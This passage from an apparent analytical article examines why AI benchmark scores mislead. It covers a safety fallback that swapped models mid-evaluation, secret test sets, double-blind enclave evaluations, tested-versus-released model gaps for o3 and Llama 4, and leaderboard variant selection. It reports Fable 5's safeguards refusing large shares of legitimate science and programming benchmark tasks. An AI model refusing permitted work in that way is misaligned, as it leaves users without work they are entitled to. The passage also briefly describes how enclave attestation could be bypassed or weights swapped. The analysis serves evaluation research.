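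Users of the apps see a message when the weaker model takes over, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another article in the newsletter. But some evaluators ran their tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

Anthropic's 5% figure was a poor guide to benchmarks, because they contain far more difficult science and programming than ordinary conversations do. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 refused about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was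 100%, so a score published there under Fable 5's name would be very weak evidence of the model's capabilities.

Artificial Analysis counted the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in place of Fable 5. Scored this way, Fable 5 came first on the index with 64.9, about four points ahead of Opus 4.8. That lead probably came mainly from tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, because the two entries should have scored about the same on the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and finished with 53%. Fable 5's own answers earned at least 44 of those 53 points, even if Opus 4.8 got every refused question right.

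Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback and one that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

Neither number is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, but together they come close to giving it, provided that both describe the same set of answers:

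- Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly.
- Opus 4.8 must have supplied the other correct answers, which were 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62% of the questions.
- The remaining 6.82% were wrong, and the published scores don't show which model got them wrong.
- If Fable 5 made all the mistakes, it answered 55.56 + 6.82 = 62.38% of the questions and got 55.56 / 62.38, or 89%, of them right. If Opus 4.8 made them all, Fable 5 got everything it answered right.

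Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore 89% to 100%, and it refused to answer 38% to 44% of the test questions. Its safeguards caused these refusals, so a reader who saw only its 94th place might wrongly conclude that the model was bad at science.

Agents' Last Exam instead separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those where Opus 4.8 stepped in. On the tasks it completed alone, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Where Opus 4.8 had stepped in, the pass rate was 17.6%. The composite was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. These figures don't quite fit the reported refusal rate. If 35% of the tasks had involved Opus 4.8, the composite should have been about 21%, so the paper may have weighted or classified some tasks differently.

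| Treatment of flagged prompts | What the score measures | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the answers from Opus 4.8 | What a user receives with the fallback on | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond |
| Count refusals as failures | What an API user receives with the fallback off | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Leave the affected tasks out | How the model performs on tasks that its safeguards let through | 22.8% on Agents' Last Exam |

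A buyer needs a score that reflects what it will receive, which varies greatly with its work. On the Vals Index, which covers economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An accounting firm could probably ignore the safeguards, while a biology laboratory might pay for Fable 5 and get Opus 4.8 for much of the day. An investor comparing Anthropic with its rivals instead needs a measure of the model's capability, and scores that count refusals as failures would badly mislead them.

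*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This is too strong for topics the classifiers didn't flag, where evaluators with access to the logs could measure the model. It is right about the flagged topics, because outside evaluators couldn't independently test Mythos 5 at the time, and a high score on ordinary programming tasks is only indirect evidence about cybersecurity or biology. The article also notes that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. A later test could therefore give a different score even if the model had not changed, so evaluators need to record the date and the fallback rate with each result.

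### Secret tests and secret models

A data retention rule also kept one well-known test from being run on Fable 5. From June 9, Anthropic retained prompts to its Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days on every platform, even for organisations that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt.

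The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning and keeps some of the questions secret. It declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions on its servers for a month. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The risk of a leak was probably small. Anthropic said its employees could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Abstract puzzles would seldom be flagged. Anthropic also said that reviewers could not copy or export the text, that a tamper-proof log recorded each access, and that it would not train new models on the data. But ARC Prize couldn't check any of this from outside, and it can't make questions secret again once they have leaked. Withholding the test was a reasonable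 way to protect it, though it left readers without a held-out result. The missing score doesn't count against Fable 5, because ARC Prize's reasons were unrelated to how well the model might do.

Deleting the data sooner would have reduced the problem but not removed it, because any question sent through an ordinary API reaches the developer's computers in readable form, even if the developer promises to store nothing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that this is why ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not use its fully held-out set.

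Bucknall and colleagues call the general conflict a mutual privacy problem. Let P stand for what a party wants to keep private and R for what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

For Fable 5, Anthropic required prompts that ARC Prize wanted to keep private. Evaluators, in turn, often need details about the model that developers don't want to disclose, including exactly which version they are testing. Bucknall and colleagues explain that developers have a commercial reason to be vague about versions, because the version that scores best in an evaluation may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. This would help an evaluator who trusts the developer to attach the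 right identifier, but the developer's server could attach the same identifier to any model's answers.

Anthropic has since relaxed its rule. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that enterprise customers could keep the prompts and answers on their own servers. Until that arrangement is fully available, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors without retention for "their own internal business applications". Running a public benchmark may not qualify. The new arrangement also still includes automated safety monitoring, so evaluators would have to trust software that processes their questions.

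### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind has tried a technical way around the conflict. On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already on public sale.

The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, that no model had ever processed. The Singapore institute used its own. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied the program that coordinated the two sides. OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,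 frontier-class AI model* says that trial used only GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset.

The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into it, which the chip uses to produce digital signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software being loaded, then signs the hashes to produce a record called an attestation.

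The technical report, by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, sets out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
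3. Each side asks for the attestation and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
4. If their programs have to fit closely together, each side can first upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code. It may hide parts of the code, but a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
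6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side, or sides, they have chosen.

When all of this works, the evaluator has good evidence that the enclave is running the software it approved and that nobody at the developer can read its prompts. The developer has similar evidence that its weights will stay inside the enclave. Both still have to assume that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer aren't working together against them.

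The pilot did not fully meet these conditions, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini's code includes proprietary components that Google's engineers could not replace in time, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or check it all against the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get identical hashes, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so Google was the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the checking process. The evaluators still depended on Google, though much less than they would have with an ordinary API.

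Software mistakes can also defeat an enclave whose hardware works perfectly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of another service that runs AI in enclaves. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one case, the system computed its hash before loading configuration files. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to make the enclave run harmful code without changing the hash.

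The technical report shows that two organisations could run a test this way, but it gives no scores and no new evidence of what Gemini can do. Extending the method to the strongest models will take more work, because the pilot used one Nvidia H100 processor and the largest models need many connected together. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort, which could be a serious obstacle in the last days before a release.

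The pilot also left open the question Artificial Analysis had asked about Reflection 70B. The attestation covers the software that the enclave loads, but the developer uploads the weights afterwards as a private file, and no step in the procedure compares them with the weights served to the public. A developer could upload a stronger model under the same name, and the test would run correctly on the wrong model. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was already on sale, an evaluator could have checked for a swap by comparing the enclave's answers to some ordinary prompts with answers from the public API. For an unreleased model, that comparison is impossible until release.

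A stronger solution would use the same hardware for the public service. The enclave in the test could publish a hash of the weights, and the service could attest to the same hash whenever a customer asked. Part of this already exists commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave under a publicly verifiable policy, which specifies the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. For a product like Fable 5, the attestation would also have to cover the classifiers and the fallback. Otherwise a customer could confirm that the right model was running and still get an answer from a different one.

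## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: the tested version was not the released one

Developers keep changing a model between its first tests and its release, so an accurate score can describe a model that customers never get. This happened with OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, both released in April 2025. These older models are still useful examples because outside organizations scored both the version used for the announcement and the version that was released.

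### The o3 that ARC Prize tested

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and invited the ARC Prize Foundation to present its results. The foundation's test at the time, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that the scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024.

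ARC Prize ran o3 on 100 puzzles from its semi-private set, at two compute levels that OpenAI chose. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much compute. At the price OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, the first setting would cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve them.

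OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. ARC Prize tested it within a week and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), which calls the December model o3-preview.

| Model | Setting | Score on the semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
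| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning | No valid score |

The April analysis labels the settings behind both the 75.7% and the 41% "low", but they were very different. The six-sample run in December used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, while the released model's low setting favours speed and short reasoning. The 35-point difference therefore reflects changes in both the model and the amount of computing used.

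At its high setting, the released model often timed out. It answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That 82% isn't directly comparable with the preview's 87.5%, because the answers that came back first were more often correct and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. The model got about 30 puzzles right, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30%, if every missing answer was wrong, to 93%, if every one was right. ARC Prize sensibly kept the result off its leaderboard.

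OpenAI confirmed five differences between the two versions. The released o3 was a different model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* describes as smaller, with a different architecture. It could take in images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers couldn't buy as much computing per question as OpenAI had used in December. OpenAI had trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on ARC puzzles.

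OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC's public training set, which is separate from the semi-private test puzzles, so this training did not leak the test. ARC Prize disclosed it with the scores. Practice on similar puzzles probably helped, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without it, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it raised the score.

ARC Prize's December result was therefore correct, but only for the model it tested, with that training and those computing budgets. It was strong evidence that OpenAI had built a system that could solve these puzzles, which would interest an investor or a rival laboratory. It was much less useful to a company planning to buy o3, because the released model differed from the tested one in nearly every respect that could affect the score.

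### Why did Epoch AI get 10% when OpenAI got 25%?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, unpublished math problems. Rival models solved about 2%. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI reported that the released o3 had solved only about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have reported a higher score because it used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's December test covered 180 problems, while Epoch AI's covered 290. Another possible reason is that OpenAI changed the model before release. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general.

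The larger problem set can't explain the whole gap if it still contained the original 180 problems. A score of 25% on those means 45 were solved. A model that solved the same 45 and failed all 110 new problems would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%.

The gap might have appeared even without the change of model, because a similar one had already appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32% for o3-mini at high reasoning effort with Epoch AI's 11%. OpenAI said its figure counted only first attempts, so repeated attempts don't explain the difference. In OpenAI's results, o3-mini also scored 28% on the hardest tier, so a harder mix of problems would probably not have lowered its overall score much. This suggests that the difference came from the harness or the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed.

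The best evidence about the gap comes from OpenAI's own December figures. Mark Chen, its research chief, had attributed the 25% to aggressive use of computing power, and the published results also included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's later score (BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). OpenAI produced both figures before it changed the model and before Epoch AI enlarged the benchmark, so neither change can explain the difference between them. Computing power, perhaps together with the harness, probably accounts for most of the gap with Epoch AI's score too, although the lower bound could have matched that score partly by coincidence.

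OpenAI put the higher figure in the headline, but it had also published a lower bound that was close to the released model's score. A reader who wanted to predict that score should have used the lower bound.

### OpenAI owned the questions

When OpenAI announced the 25%, few people knew how closely it was involved in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but a planned held-out set. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

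Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it disclosed the partnership but not who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI later admitted that its agreement had never prevented it from telling them this.

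Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had not yet answered when asked whether it had used its access in training o3 anyway. Gary Marcus, the critic quoted in the headline, thought the whole presentation of o3 was misleading.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, and Epoch AI's later result is some evidence that it didn't. If the released o3 had memorised the answers, it should have solved far more than 10% of the problems. But the preview was a different model, so this result doesn't rule out that the preview had memorised them. A developer that has the problems and answers could also keep a promise not to train on them and still use them to raise its score, by adjusting its harness or choosing the checkpoint that does best.

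Epoch AI's safeguard was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising this set when it published the terms, some time after the o3 announcement, so the set could not have been used to check the 25% score at the time of the announcement. It is also weaker than a true held-out test, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. But it would expose a model that had only memorised the supplied solutions.

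FrontierMath is now nearly exhausted as a test of the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, in September 2026, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The 25% score was an accurate sign in 2024 of where AI mathematics was heading, even though the released o3 didn't reach it. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

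### The experimental Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models in early April 2025. The launch text, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, said that an "experimental chat version" of the larger model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score ranked second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

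Meta entered an experimental version of Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard, different from the one people could download. It had tuned the experimental version for conversation, which helps when visitors vote for the answer they like better. With LMArena's adjustment for length and formatting, that version fell from second place to fifth (The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*). When LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

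LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could judge the answers themselves. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Meta replied that it often tries out variants and that this one was optimised for chat. It denied inflating its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

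Meta had disclosed the substitution only by calling the tested model an "experimental chat version". Even readers who noticed the phrase could not tell how much the two versions differed. LMArena could measure the difference within days because the released weights were public, as they were with Reflection 70B.

### How much does picking the best of 27 scores help?

Meta had also tried many other variants on LMArena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and Google had 10. Developers could see each private score and publish only the best.

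The researchers found these models through automated visits to the site, about 150 a day, in which they asked the unnamed models who had trained them. Such answers can be wrong, as the Reflection case showed, and models that other companies build on Llama may also name Meta. Most of the 27 identified themselves as Meta's at least ten times, but a few did so only once or twice, so the count is slightly uncertain. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complaints about how LMArena treated Cohere's models.

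Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of one model, each with a true score of 1300:

1. Each copy collects 3,000 votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 347.4/√n points after n votes, which is 6.3 points here.
2. About two-thirds of the copies will therefore score between 1294 and 1306.
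3. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.
4. The best copy will score about 1300 + 2.0 × 6.3, or 1313. If the developer publishes only that score, it gains about 13 points without having a better model.

The gain grows slowly with the number of copies and shrinks as votes accumulate.

| Identical copies tested | Average gain after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes | After 10,000 votes |
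|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Singh and colleagues estimate the gain as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of copies. This approximation is too high when N is small. For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, it gives 17.7 points, while the exact average is 14.3.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on LMArena's real leaderboard, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not show a real difference. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only the better of two scores still benefits from the noise.

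A gain of 13 points is still small. It would make an evenly matched model appear to win 52% of the time. If four models fit into a gap of 17 points, 13 points might move a model three places, though the spacing varies along the leaderboard. That can't explain a fall of thirty places, so the experimental Maverick must have been much better than the released one at winning votes.

Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best one brings a larger gain than it would among identical variants, and most of that gain is genuine. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With that spread and 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 would score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points would reflect a better model and 4 would be luck. The 38 points accurately describe what users get only if the developer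 releases the winning variant. They also measure success with LMArena's visitors, which may not carry over to other work.

### LMArena's answer and its new rules

LMArena, now called Arena, rejected the paper's larger figures. The first version reported that private testing could add 100 points or more. LMArena replied that this number came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. The revised paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants that differ in quality, although one summary box still has the old figure of 100 points for 10 variants.

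LMArena also said that any gain from luck fades as fresh votes arrive after release. This is true, but how fast it fades depends on whether the old votes still count. For example, if the winner of the 27 copies receives 2,000 fresh votes on top of its original 3,000, pooling all the votes leaves 13 × 3,000 / 5,000, or about 8 points, of its 13-point gain. Counting only the fresh votes removes the gain at once.

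On fairness, LMArena said it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear, so smaller developers may not have known to ask.

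The rules have since changed. From May 2025, LMArena (2025) marked a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and removed the label after 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers whose models join the leaderboard before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. Any score based on pre-release votes is now preliminary, however many variants the developer tested.

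These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, but they include no method for detecting a mismatch between the tested and released versions of a closed model. Developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw the ones that do badly. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit developers to about three variants at a time and to publish every score. Arena has done neither, so readers still can't learn how many variants a developer tested to get a winning score.

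### Scores still depend on the computing budget

The gap between o3's two December scores was an early example of more compute raising a model's scores, an effect that has since grown. In *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study, Britain's AI Security Institute gave AI agents increasingly large token budgets and recorded how their scores changed. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In the institute's own set of hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the agents had at least 10 million tokens.

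Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. One of the institute's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models couldn't do it.

The token budget also changes estimates of the time horizon. AISI calculated the length of hacking task that the strongest models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so even a comparison that gives every model the same small budget can understate a new model's improvement over older ones.

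AISI concludes that evaluators should publish a curve showing a model's scores at different computing budgets. With such a curve for o3, a buyer could have looked up the score at the budget it could afford. Testing at several budgets costs more, and AISI doesn't yet know whether results at small budgets can predict results at large ones. Extra computing also doesn't improve scores on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because the models had no way to check their own answers.

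AISI has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for some of its trend estimates. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The capped figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the most a model can do.

Developers have an incentive to report their highest scores. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 said its scores were "the maximum at any effort". The first version of the post gave an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.5% on a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI later changed to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The same problem had occurred with o3, but this time it made the model OpenAI was replacing look better.

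The harness had an even larger effect. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. The lower score was still well above that of every other released model, so the choice of harness didn't change which model led. But the difference would matter a great deal to a customer who expected 99.9% and had only ordinary tools.

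### Public and private test sets

Benchmark builders keep questions private mainly to prevent contamination. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. The older problems had been online long enough to enter its training data.

A test builder with both public and private questions can compare a model's scores on the two sets to check whether it had seen some of the public answers. At the lower compute setting, the o3 preview scored 82.8% on ARC Prize's 400 public puzzles and 75.7% on the 100 semi-private ones. This 7-point gap is weak evidence either way, because the difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points and the two sets may not be equally hard.

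| Test set | Who has the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | Everyone | Models may have trained on the answers |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private puzzles | ARC Prize, and developers whose servers have processed them | Outsiders can't rerun the test |
| FrontierMath, main set in 2025 | Epoch AI and OpenAI | One developer had the answers |
| FrontierMath, 50 held-out problems | Epoch AI, with OpenAI receiving only the statements | A developer could solve the problems itself |
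| Arena | Visitors write new prompts, which go to the developers | Votes reward style as well as substance |

Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The proposal is a sensible way to address contamination. Judging by FrontierMath, the builder should also disclose who paid for the questions and who has copies, because even a well-documented private test can give one competitor an advantage.

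Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Outsiders could not look for these errors because Epoch AI has published only twelve problems. The o3 scores of 10% and 25% both came from the older version, which may have marked some correct answers wrong.

Private sets also tend to be small, because experts have to write every question and the benchmark's builder can't reuse those that leak. Tier 4 of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, 41 of them private, so each private problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. While OpenAI was revising its GPT-6 Astra launch post, the Tier 4 score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% (36 problems solved) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34).

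## SubQ: outside tests commissioned by the developer

ARC Prize, Epoch AI and LMArena tested o3 and Llama 4 on benchmarks they ran themselves. A little-known developer can instead pay a testing company to run existing benchmarks on its model. Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, did this twice in 2026 to support an unusually large claim about its first model, SubQ.

On May 5, Dangel (2026), then Subquadratic's chief executive, said in *Introducing SubQ* that a research version of SubQ had a context window of 12 million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the leading models had a limit of about 1 million tokens. He also said that the computation SubQ needed grew only in proportion to the length of the text, and that its scores were close to those of the leading models. If these claims were true, a customer could put a whole archive into one prompt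 instead of using search software to pick out passages first.

### Why long texts are expensive

Most language models use dense attention, which compares every token in a text with every other token. A text of n tokens requires about n² comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the number, and going from 1 million tokens to 12 million multiplies it by 144. Sparse attention compares each token with only a small number of others, k, which reduces the total to about n × k.

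The hard part is choosing those k tokens. If the model has to look at every token to find the relevant ones, the search itself takes about n² steps. Millidge (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, points out that many sparse methods search this way, so they run faster than dense attention but their compute still grows with the square of the length. Millidge's method arranges summaries of the text in a tree and searches it from the top down, which lets each search skip most of the text. Its compute grows more slowly than the square of the length, but still faster than the length itself. Subquadratic claims that SubQ's compute grows only in proportion to length, for both the search and the comparisons.

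The results Millidge published in October make Subquadratic's claim more plausible than it looked in May. The closest precedent at that time was a model that the start-up Magic.dev announced in August 2024, with a context window of 100 million tokens and a similar claim about efficiency. Cuth (2026), in *Real company. Unverified claims*, compares SubQ with this model, which no outsider had validated by May 2026.

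### What outsiders could see at the launch

Subquadratic offered its first product, SubQ 1M-Preview, in a private beta and did not release the weights. In June, The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reported that tens of thousands of people had joined the waiting list and only a handful had access. Everyone else had to rely on the company's figures, some of which an unnamed third party had verified.

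The choice of rival models made SubQ look better. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Dangel compared SubQ's 81.8% with 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On MRCR, which hides several target passages in a long text, he instead used the newer Opus 4.7, which scored only 32.2%. Cuth notes that Subquadratic's own home page listed Opus 4.7 at 87.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, nearly six points above SubQ.

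### What Appen tested

Subquadratic hired Appen, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, to test SubQ. *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reported the first results on May 11. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reported results for the next version on June 16.

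| Test | Length of text | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of attention (May) | 1 million tokens | 5 timed runs | 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 |
| RULER, mostly finding and tracking facts (May) | 128,000 tokens | 13 tasks, 100 questions each | 95.6% |
| MRCR with eight targets (May) | 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 100 questions | 86.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (May) | Not a test of length | Not given in the summary | 81.8% |
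| Finding one fact (June) | 1 and 2 million tokens | 50 questions at each length | 100% |
| Finding one fact, "nano" model (June) | 6 and 12 million tokens | 50 questions at each length | 98% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems (June) | Not a test of length | 1,055 problems, four attempts each | 89.7% solved at least once |

Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh state that Appen had only API access to SubQ, without weights or training data. But they also report measurements from a profiler, a tool that records what a program does on a chip. API users can't normally run a profiler on a developer's servers, and they don't explain in their published summary how Appen got the measurements. Appen may have received the attention code separately, or Subquadratic's staff may have run the profiler for Appen. If the staff ran it, the speed result would be partly self-reported.

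Subquadratic appears to have chosen at least the long-text tests in June. Its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) explains why "we selected" the single-fact test and RULER, and credits Appen with verifying the results.

### Does a faster component make a faster model?

The speed results are good evidence that the time SubQ's attention needs grows almost exactly in proportion to text length between 128,000 and 1 million tokens. When Appen made the text eight times longer over that range, SubQ's attention time increased by a factor of 7.95. The time for FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for dense attention, increased by a factor of 66.55.

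Beyond 1 million tokens, Subquadratic relied on extrapolation. Dangel said SubQ cut the computing needed for attention almost 1,000-fold at 12 million tokens. Appen counted 62.8 times fewer arithmetic operations at 1 million. If the computing for dense attention grows with the square of the input length, and SubQ's grows in proportion to the length, the ratio at 12 million should be 12 times larger, or about 750. Subquadratic also said the model examines 0.13% of the relationships between tokens, which implies a ratio of about 770. Both estimates are well below Dangel's figure, though either would still be an enormous saving.

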